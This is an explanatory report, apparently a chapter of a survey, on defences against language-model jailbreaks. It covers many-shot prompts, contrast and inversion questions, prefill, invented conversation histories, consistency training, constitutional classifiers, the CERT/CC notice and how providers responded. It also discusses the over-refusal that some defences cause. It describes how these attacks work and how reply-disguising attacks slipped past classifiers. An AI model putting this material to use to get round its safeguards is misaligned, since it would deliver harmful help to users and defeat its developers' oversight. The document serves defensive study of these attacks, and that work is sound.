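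Intent-aware reasoning may work partly because one of its instructions fits this jailbreak unusually well. Besides refusing, the model must not write any contrasting content that could support harmful behaviour. A developer who had never seen a contrast question would be unlikely to include this instruction. However, the reverse-thinking method, as the researchers describe it, has no such instruction and did slightly better overall.

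Both defences also worked on other jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped every attempt with the six other jailbreaks, although none of those had succeeded more than about 11% of the time. On Gemma 2 9B, they reduced the average success rate of these jailbreaks from about 14% to about 2%.

The comparison measures only how often attacks succeed, so a model that refused every request for a contrast would get a perfect score. Before using these instructions in a product, a developer would need to know how the model handles harmless contrasts, such as a request for a clear complaint letter and an unclear one. The instructions also make the model write an analysis before each answer, which takes time and computation.

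*SAID* (2025) proposes a more systematic check of this kind. The model lists the separate aims behind a prompt, then receives each one on its own with a short safety reminder in front. If the model refuses any of them, the system rejects the whole prompt. For a contrast question, this could separate the harmful half from the protective half that makes the question look acceptable.

Rejecting a prompt whenever the model refuses any one of its aims makes wrongful rejections more likely. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless aim with probability *f*, and a prompt contains *m* harmless aims, the chance of wrongly rejecting the prompt is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m* when the errors are independent. With a hypothetical error rate of 2% and three aims, it is about 6%. The rule's designers accept the extra refusals because they consider a missed attack worse.

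*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes training a model on examples in which it works out the intent of an instruction before responding. In one variant, the researchers attached a special system prompt to only part of the training data. This made the defence stronger but severely reduced the model's usefulness.

### Can training stop many-shot jailbreaks?

Ordinary safety training hadn't reduced the exponent of the many-shot power law, so Anthropic's researchers trained a model against the attack directly. They fine-tuned it on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. Harmful replies started out less likely, but each added example helped the attacker about as much as before.

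Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own replies and a scoring model penalises harmful ones, gave the same result. The researchers trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 this way, replacing the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts, again of up to ten examples. The intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. Neither kind of training noticeably raised the floor of the curve, a change that would have limited the attack at any prompt length.

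Ackerman and Panickssery got a much better result in April 2025 by combining two measures on Llama 3.1 8B. They removed the real role tags from user input, so an attacker faking a conversation had to invent substitutes. They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts where the last reply returns to good behaviour, half of them with the standard tags and half with invented ones. The training data also included ordinary conversations and number sequences to complete, to preserve the model's ability to chat and to learn from examples.

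They tested four sets of requests with up to 48 examples, or 28 for the third set. Two language models judged the replies, and the table averages their verdicts:

| Share of replies judged inappropriate | No defence | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
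| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The results were similar for the probability of particular harmful replies. After fine-tuning, adding examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful requests, the probability still rose, but only about half as quickly as with tag removal alone.

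Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal. The researchers tested both models on 200 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 truly harmful ones. The fine-tuned model declined significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and no fewer of the harmful ones. It also did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. The one clear loss was in style. In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23% of the time.

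### Why did the two training experiments differ?

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training reduced the slope because it included invented role tags. They report that a model fine-tuned without those examples didn't resist the attack beyond its training set. The invented tags may have taught the model more generally that a conversation pasted into a user's message isn't a record of what the assistant said. This would fit the idea that models misjudge who wrote a text, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

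Prompt length is an equally good explanation. Anthropic trained on up to ten examples and tested on three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers and 65 of insults, then tested on at most 48. Their flat curves therefore cover only lengths used in training. Anthropic tested whether the resistance extends to longer prompts, which is what matters when an attacker can choose the length.

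Where the slope did persist, a rough projection is possible. For the first set of harmful requests, the published line for the model with both defences is approximately:

log(negative log-likelihood) = 0.10 − 0.013 × (number of times the examples have doubled)

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood falls to about 1, where its logarithm is zero. The line reaches that point after 7.7 doublings, or about 200 examples. They put the figure at about 256 examples and 32,000 tokens, which is four times the 8,192-token limit they worked with. However, Llama 3.1 8B can process about 128,000 tokens, so if the line continues, a prompt long enough to jailbreak the model would fit easily.

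The models also differ, which matters most for tag removal. Invented tags made the attack much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, but changing the labels seemed to make it stronger on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the attack weakened on Llama partly because the small model was bad at following unfamiliar tags. A more capable model would follow them, so removing the real tags would probably protect it less.

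They also tried and rejected two other approaches. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered either had too little effect or disrupted its normal use of context. The other approach was to train the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies so that it would learn to tell them from its own. This flattened the curves remarkably well, but they considered it too dangerous because the model might also learn the harmful behaviour.

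Fine-tuning can protect an open-weight model when someone else runs it and the developer can't strip tags or add a filter. But anyone with the weights can train the protection away.

### Training a model to ignore the jailbreak

Many models refuse a plain request but answer it when it is placed inside a jailbreak. In consistency training, the developer records the model's reply to the plain request, then trains the model to reply the same way to the jailbreak version. Nobody has to write example answers, and if the developer's policy changes, newly recorded replies will reflect the change.

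Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this on several Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped them in role-play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model had refused the plain version and answered the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on a separate set of clearly harmful requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

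The trained model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests. The researchers measured this on harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, so the drop should be smaller in ordinary use. Some of the drop was due to the settings they selected. Milder settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

A second version makes the trade-off easier to see. Here the developer trains the model's internal activity on the wrapped request to match its activity on the plain one, without specifying any reply. Averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two of harmless ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash did as follows:

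| What training matches | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Matching internal activity had almost no effect on harmless requests, but it left most of the problem unsolved. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding training examples of acceptable requests that look harmful would reduce the over-refusal. They left these examples out to compare the methods without them.

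Later work suggests that a good part of the cost comes from training on fixed, prerecorded replies. In the version that Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) describe in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model writes a new reply to the jailbreak at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that reply:

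score = log P(token | jailbreak, trained model) − log P(token | plain request, frozen copy)

Suppose the trained model assigns an agreeable opening word a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy, given only the bare request, assigns it 0.1%. The score is log 600, or about 6.4, and training makes that word less likely. Where the two probabilities are similar, the score is close to zero and training changes little.

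Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests with matching jailbreaks and tested them on 100 others. Before training, 32 to 38 of the test jailbreaks worked on each model. Afterwards, at most one did. The older method was nearly as effective on this test, with at most four jailbreaks working on each model.

They then trained another language model to attack each defended model, rewarding it whenever it got a harmful answer. This attacker broke 97% of the undefended cases on average, and about 1% or fewer against the new method. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method, ranging from about 5% broken to 87%, so it isn't clear how much better the new method is against this attacker. The new method's result is still valuable because the attacker could adapt to it.

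One model, gpt-oss-20b, lost far more ability with the older method of jailbreak training than with the new one. After training with the older method, it scored below 10% on each of three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. It kept much of its ability with the new method, but generating and scoring fresh replies makes training more expensive.

The jailbreaks in these studies were mainly role-play and similar framings, so they are indirect evidence about the two families here. Consistency training should suit many-shot prompts quite well, because the plain version is just the final request without the examples, but the model could learn to ignore examples in general. Contrast questions are harder to train on this way. A developer would want the model to answer the protective half and leave out the harmful half, but a model that replied as if it had seen only the harmful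 request would refuse both.

### Checking the reply

A filter on the prompt can detect little in a contrast question, because the wording is ordinary and half of it is a request for protection. If the attack works, though, the reply usually contains the harmful material in plain language, because the attacker has to be able to read it. When the cinema's visitor asks for a spoiler-free summary and its opposite, a filter that searches for the harbour master's name will find it in the reply but not in the request.

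An output classifier is a separate model that reads the reply and can block it. A classifier that reads only the reply has an advantage against many-shot prompts, because the examples in the prompt can't influence it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The researchers wrote a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, the "constitution", and had a language model generate requests and replies for each. The examples on permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, train the classifiers not to block harmless text. Before training, the researchers translated and reworded this material and added known jailbreaks.

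At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it ends the reply when the estimate passes a threshold. A user who asks a contrast question can therefore read the protective advice as it appears, and the classifier can end the reply when the harmful half begins. It may act slightly late, and the researchers found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the part users would have seen before the cut was already harmful.

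### Thousands of hours of attacks

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports the researchers considered got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When they required similar detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

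Participants tried few-shot attacks among many other methods, but no successful report relied on many-shot jailbreaking. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some replaced the harmful question with a vaguer, innocent-looking one, and others elicited very long answers that scored points by covering so much. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

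This early version would have been useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Strong resistance to jailbreaks is much easier to achieve when a system refuses that much traffic.

A random sample of the participants' prompts gives a rough estimate of how much each defence contributed. The prompts succeeded on 16% of attempts against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of what had got past the input classifier. The starting rates are low because many participants had changed the question so much that even an unrestricted model gave no harmful answer.

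The researchers then built a version that needed less computation, designed it to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry, so people with legitimate questions close to the forbidden subject were most affected.

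### The 2026 version

The main weakness of an output classifier used alone is that some replies look harmless without the request. If the cinema's visitor first gets the assistant to call the harbour master "the gardener", the reply "the gardener is the smuggler" gives away the ending, but a classifier that sees only the reply can't detect this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the first system by disguising replies in this way and by scattering pieces of harmful requests through harmless text.

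Such disguises make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without them, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used them. A classifier can therefore make a successful jailbreak less useful by forcing the attacker to use a disguise, though the gap between the two attack scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

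The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This caught more attacks but cost half as much again to run, so they added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges on. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it writes:

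P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *activity* + *b*)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The main model has already computed the activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers average its output over neighbouring tokens, because a single odd word could otherwise raise a false alarm. They also train it so that it can rate the harmless start of an exchange as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful, as happens when a contrast question succeeds.

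When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The pair did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation, compared with the first system | Real traffic refused |
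|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the earlier classifiers. If those classifiers added about as much as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the main model. The researchers also ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused about one request in 2,000.

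The evidence for greater resistance is weaker because so few attempts succeeded. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If successes arrive at random, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none even with no improvement. Results from the other new systems also suggest greater resistance, but the researchers changed the questions and rewards, and the systems protected different models.

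No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The case for using these classifiers against contrast questions still rests on inference. Sachdeva and colleagues did not include an output classifier among their seven baselines, and their questions worked best on fraud, which classifiers trained on rules about weapons aren't meant to catch. The chemical-weapons constitution lists phishing and Ponzi schemes among the subjects its classifiers should let through. A fraud classifier would have to distinguish scam instructions from warnings that overlap with them, so it would probably refuse more harmless requests than the weapons classifiers do.

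## How have providers responded?

Providers seldom describe in detail the defences they use. They are most open about changes to their APIs, because an unannounced change would break their customers' software. The fullest public account of how providers responded to an inversion prompt comes from an outside organisation.

### The notice on asking how not to reply

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University collects reports of security flaws, passes them to the affected companies and then publishes a notice. On 25 April 2025 it published notice VU#667211 on two jailbreaks. The first, called "Inception", leads a model into a fictional scenario and from there into a second one where its usual rules don't apply. The second, reported by Jacob Liddle, is an inversion prompt that asks the model how it should not reply to a request.

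The CERT Coordination Center lists seven services on which the inversion prompt worked with almost the same wording: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral AI's service. Once the prompt had worked, a user could alternate between ordinary and forbidden questions, so the effect lasted beyond a single reply.

CERT/CC adds in the machine-readable version of the notice that the prompt imitated a message from another AI. Some of its success may therefore have come from the model misjudging who was speaking, rather than from the request for a bad reply.

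CERT/CC called each jailbreak low in severity on its own. It was more worried that the same prompt worked on so many systems, and that someone could hide malicious work by doing it through a well-known service.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication, and Meta on 18 March. It did not notify X, which the notice lists as the vendor of Grok, until 8 April, 17 days before publication. Microsoft is missing from the list of vendors, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

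CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But its vendor list contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and notes that CERT/CC had received none from the other six companies.

DeepSeek's statement of 27 March mostly disputes an example in which the model seemed to reveal its system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the case a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

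The vendor list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception and "unknown" for the inversion prompt, so the only vendor statement in the notice may not be about inversion. "Not affected" probably means that DeepSeek didn't accept the report as a vulnerability, since the company had just agreed that its model could be jailbroken, and CERT/CC names DeepSeek elsewhere in the notice among the services that both jailbreaks affect.

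### What can one conclude from the notice?

The notice is good evidence that in early 2025 an inversion prompt could get forbidden material out of the leading chat services with little adaptation. CERT/CC gives no success rate, number of attempts or model versions, so we can't tell from the notice how often this happened. Larsen's repeated runs showed that small models sometimes answer a plain harmful request they usually refuse, so one or two successes on a single service would be weak evidence. Success on seven services with nearly the same wording is harder to explain by chance.

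It is much less clear who fixed what. An empty entry doesn't show that a company did nothing, because the company may have changed its service without sending a statement, or sent one after CERT/CC last revised the notice on 29 April. A company that did respond may have blocked only the reported wording. OpenAI seems to have done something similar with widely copied prompts in late 2023, and Shen and colleagues then restored part of the prompts' success rate by lightly rewording them.

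Security notices for ordinary software usually name the faulty versions and the version that fixes them, so users can check whether they are protected. CERT/CC describes its notice as a limited advisory that mainly identifies vendors rather than specific products. A provider can change a hosted chat model at any time without telling its users, who then have no version number to check.

CERT/CC's description of the weakness as "systemic" is compatible with DeepSeek's view that no architectural flaw was involved. If several companies teach refusal mainly on direct requests, their models will share the same gap, and the companies could narrow it by changing the training without changing the architecture.

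### Warning other developers first

Anthropic had already proposed a version of CERT/CC's procedure for AI companies. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and the countermeasures they had found, as software firms do with security flaws.

Anthropic followed roughly this course with many-shot jailbreaking. It shared the details in confidence with academic researchers and competing companies, added some countermeasures to its own systems, and published the attack on 2 April 2024. The company expected others to discover the attack soon, because it was simple and researchers had already studied versions with fewer examples. It also wanted more people to work on a fix while models were still too weak, in its view, to pose catastrophic risks.

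A year later, other researchers, Ackerman and Panickssery, tested a training method meant to solve the problem, and they published enough detail for any developer to try it.

Anthropic did not name the countermeasures it had deployed. It discussed shortening the context window, which would have prevented the attack entirely but would also have stopped other users from sending long prompts. In its research, modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked much better than fine-tuning and cut the attack's success rate to as little as 2%.

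Anthropic wrote that it was still studying such methods and their effect on usefulness, including for the then-new Claude 3 models. The announcement doesn't show that customers got this particular defence, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the attack would have worked against the product.

Anthropic has since lengthened its models' context windows, which gives attackers room for more examples. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a one-million-token window left its test phase for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, also has one. Such a window would hold almost 3,000 examples of the length Anthropic's researchers used against Claude 2.0, so protection against many-shot prompts now has to come from training and filters.

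### Replies that disappear

Before publishing *Involuntary Jailbreak*, Guo and colleagues also sent their prompt to the organisations whose models they had tested. They warned readers that some of the paper's examples might no longer work as a result. They thought a provider could easily detect and block that one prompt, but would have much more trouble with its countless variants.

Guo and colleagues saw another kind of defence when they tried the prompt on several chat websites. A site would display a complete reply, then remove it within a few seconds if it contained unsafe material. They thought DeepSeek and OpenAI were perhaps using filters of this kind. They described the tests as preliminary and gave no figures, so it isn't known how many unsafe replies stayed on the screen.

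If the cinema's website worked this way, a visitor who asked for a spoiler-free summary and its opposite would learn that the harbour master is the smuggler moments before the website deleted the sentence. A user can't read several pages of technical instructions in the few seconds before they are deleted, but can copy the text or record the screen.

A filter like this may still be useful to the provider, which learns that its model has produced something unsafe and can review the account's other requests. But if the filter is part of the website, it doesn't check replies sent through the API.

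### Which providers still accept prefill?

Prefill is easier to block than the other techniques here. Before a request reaches the model, a program can reject it if its last message is an assistant reply, without having to assess whether any of the content is harmful.

OpenAI doesn't offer prefill in its API. A commenter explained why in the company's developer forum, in the thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. They would have liked to release the feature because it is so useful for steering a model, but "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, identifies the commenter as an OpenAI engineer.

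Writing on the Alignment Forum as an OpenAI employee, Ted Sanders urged Anthropic to disable prefill too (*All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*). He thought all the major providers could plausibly agree to do without it, but that the longer some held out, the more likely the others were to give up. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf gave one reason for keeping the feature: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill".

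This argument is reasonable for the subjects those classifiers cover, because an output classifier judges the text of a reply no matter who wrote the opening words. The argument doesn't apply to other subjects. The published rules concern weapons, so someone using prefill to get help with a scam would have to get past only the model's own training.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefill as a "powerful technique". Anthropic dropped it in Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that both models return an error if a developer uses prefill, and tells developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead.

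Anthropic's release note for Opus 4.6 gives no reason for the change to prefill, so it may not have been only a response to jailbreaks. Prefill had never worked with extended thinking, the setting in which Claude reasons before it replies, and Fable 5.2 always reasons first. The feature may have become awkward to support as well as risky.

Other providers differ, and some treat one model differently from another. Do tested 11 models through four providers. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* covers Claude on Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* covers DeepSeek's own service.

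| Where the request goes | Model | Reply begun by the caller | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5.2 | Rejected | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's API | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Rejected | Do |
| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | Rejected | Do |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude, no version given | Accepted | AWS |
| Google Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejected | Do |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepted | Do |
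| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Accepted | Do |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek's models | Accepted, as a test feature | DeepSeek |
| The user's own server | Open-weight models | Accepted | Do |

Do describes Bedrock as a provider that blocks prefill, based on the two models that rejected it there. But AWS's instructions explain how to use prefill with Claude, so Bedrock evidently has no single rule for every model. Mistral also appears to accept prefill, since the manual for LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many providers, lists it among the companies that support the feature (*Pre-fix Assistant Messages*).

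Attacks seldom worked on Azure, possibly in part because the service may not continue an assistant message placed at the end of a request. A service can accept such a request but treat the message as a finished reply, in which case the model can still refuse in its next one. In the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a developer who used a follow-up message to ask the model to continue a reply complained that it sometimes started again from the beginning.

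### How much does blocking it help?

Do made 420 attempts on each model to get malicious code or the contents of a system prompt. Among the models that the requests reached, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied most often, on 15.7% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 on 8.3%, GPT-4o on 1.4% and GPT-4o mini on 0.5%. The other three models scored zero because a block stopped the requests from reaching them, so their scores don't measure the effect of the models' own training.

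These rates are far below FAR.AI's figures for open-weight models, but the two teams tested different requests, and Do counted every attempt while FAR.AI took each request's best result across many openings. Do also reports no attempts without prefill, so the results don't show how much prefill added. Most successes came from prompts that gave the model a permissive persona and an invented earlier agreement to help, so they combined prefill with another form of response conditioning.

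Blocking prefill forces developers who relied on it to switch to system prompts or the provider's own formatting tools. It also affects safety research. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that many alignment and jailbreak evaluations work by writing part of a model's output for it. If a provider blocks prefill for everyone, outside researchers need special access to run those tests on its newest models.

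Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to allow prefill. *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* (matteoserva, 2025) added prefill to llama.cpp, a program many people use to run such models on their own computers. Do recommends that companies hosting open-weight models reject any request that ends with an assistant message. This check stops customers from prefilling through a company's service, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can skip it. FAR.AI's results therefore remain just as relevant to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights.

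### Invented conversations

A ban on prefill also doesn't stop most response conditioning. A many-shot prompt ends with a user question, so it passes the check. The same is true of the Context Compliance Attack, which The Hacker News mentioned in its report on the CERT/CC notice. In this attack, the attacker inserts an assistant reply that offers more information on a sensitive subject, then accepts the offer.

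Such insertions are possible because the application supplies the conversation history, and a service that relies only on that history can't verify that the model wrote the replies in it.

Anthropic's newest models include a partial check for altered conversations. When Claude reasons before replying, the API returns the reasoning as a separate block, which the application sends back later so that the model can build on it. Each block belongs to one conversation. AWS's *Inference using Converse API* explains that on Bedrock, the reasoning has a signature containing a code computed from all the messages in the conversation, and the request fails if anyone changes a message.

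Fable 5.2 returns an error when a developer edits the system prompt, the list of tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. This check applies to every account. The earlier Fable 5.1 returned the error by default only on accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

Suppose someone with access to the cinema's API account edits an old reply in a real conversation so that the assistant seems to have hinted at a man in uniform. Fable 5.2 rejects the request if the later reasoning is still attached, but the developer learns from the error message that removing the reasoning block will solve the problem. A completely invented conversation has no reasoning to check, and the check doesn't apply to examples that a visitor pastes into a single message.

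This makes one kind of tampering harder, since an attacker can no longer combine genuine reasoning with an altered history. But Anthropic doesn't present it as a defence against jailbreaks, and its migration guide treats a mismatch mainly as a fault in the developer's code. To block invented replies in general, a provider would have to keep the conversation on its own servers and refuse any assistant text it hadn't generated. Anthropic began testing stored conversations in November 2026, to make requests smaller and replies faster.

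### Classifiers in use

According to the migration guide, Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that can decline a request and report a category for the refusal. The developer can have declined requests retried automatically on another model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. A chemistry teacher whose question triggers a classifier by mistake may then still get an answer. However, a blocked jailbreak can also be retried this way, and the risk depends on how well the second model resists it and how much harm its answer could do. Anthropic does not allow automatic retries for requests declined as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

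Anthropic's billing rules contain a rare hint about over-refusal. In September 2026, the company resumed charging for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, biology, "frontier LLM" and the extraction of reasoning, because it said it had measured few false positives in them. Such refusals remained free in all other categories, which suggests that Anthropic was less confident that those were correct. Fraud, the subject on which contrast questions worked best in the tests by Sachdeva and colleagues, is not among the three.

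The release notes also mention refusals partway through a reply, which is where a contrast question should trigger one. A system that stops a reply partway can act before it shows the whole answer, unlike the websites that Guo and colleagues saw.

The published tests of Anthropic's classifiers don't give a separate success rate for contrast questions or many-shot prompts. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, counted all types of attack together. Anthropic concedes in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

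These classifiers wouldn't block a response that reveals the ending of the harbour thriller, because the rule against revealing it is the cinema's, not Anthropic's. The cinema would need its own filter.

### Action against accounts

Providers can also act against the person sending the prompts. This is more practical for many-shot attacks and repeated attempts than for a single contrast question, which looks much like an honest request for advice.

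Until recently, if a visitor used the cinema's assistant to seek help with a serious crime, Anthropic would see the requests coming from the cinema's account and could ban the cinema instead of the visitor. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business tell it which customer sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without affecting the rest of the business. The business can check whether a customer is restricted and request access to automatic notices, which are still in testing.

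The system depends on the business identifying its customers correctly. A banned visitor who opens a new account with the cinema may look like a new customer. The release notes don't include the number of customers Anthropic has banned or the reasons for the bans.

Anthropic also requires customers of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to let it keep their data for 30 days, unless it expressly agrees otherwise. It gives no reason in the migration guide, but stored conversations would help an investigator recognise someone who alternates forbidden questions with harmless ones, as in the CERT/CC case. The requirement is a drawback for customers with confidential data. Anthropic also verifies organisations before giving them access to Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2.

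### Paying people to find jailbreaks

Anthropic uses both public bounties and invited experts to find jailbreaks. It writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, an article about its work with two government testing bodies, that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complicated attacks. This matches its own classifier tests, in which outside experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had missed.

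OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. The top payout is now $172,000 with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). At about the same time, OpenAI announced plans to have researchers from the security firm Cathedral test its defences with OpenAI's own models. Both the bounty and the tests concern the security of the company's systems, where a typical finding might be a way to break into a server. The payout therefore doesn't indicate what OpenAI would pay for a prompt that makes ChatGPT describe a scam.

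The terms of a bounty also affect which jailbreaks people look for. In its first classifier challenge, Anthropic asked for a universal jailbreak on weapons questions. Someone with an inversion prompt that worked well on fraud and poorly on weapons would have had little reason to enter, even if the prompt worked on every major chat service.

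## Do these jailbreaks give people useful help in doing harm?

A jailbreak's success rate is the share of attempts that produce an answer a judge considers harmful. Whether those answers help anyone do harm also depends on how correct and specific they are, and on how much they add to what the person could already do. The cinema's assistant might comply but wrongly name the lighthouse keeper as the smuggler. Even if it correctly names the harbour master, a visitor who could have read that in a review gains almost nothing.

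Studies of inversion and response conditioning mostly measure whether models comply. Most evidence on the quality of jailbroken answers comes from research on other jailbreaks, and there is even less evidence on how much those answers add to what people could already do.

### Empty answers and the jailbreak tax

An early paper reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the start of one alarming answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran that example three times and read the answers to the end. Each opened much like the published one, then continued with advice too general to use. They proposed a score that gives little credit to such answers:

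score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge model rates the other two from 0 to 1. A paragraph on harbour architecture would score zero, because the judge treats an irrelevant answer as a refusal. But a convincing answer need not be correct, so a judge that hadn't seen the film might give the lighthouse-keeper answer full marks.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, and to GPT-4o answering harmless exam questions. Neither test gave the model a reason to refuse, so lower scores had to come from reduced capability. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower scores the most. But an attacker can try several jailbreaks, and taking the best one for each request gave average scores of 0.95 or more on all three safety-trained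 models.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, replaced the judge's impression with known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology and maths questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. The tax reached 92% on maths for a method in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking, with 50 to 200 examples, preserved most of the accuracy, but it got past Llama 3.1 70B's refusals on the biology questions less than 20% of the time.

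A jailbreak with a higher success rate can therefore produce fewer correct answers. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. A jailbreak that gets an answer 20% of the time, with no tax, produces correct answers to 18% of the questions. One that always gets an answer, but with a tax of 90%, produces correct answers to 9%.

### Stronger models lose less

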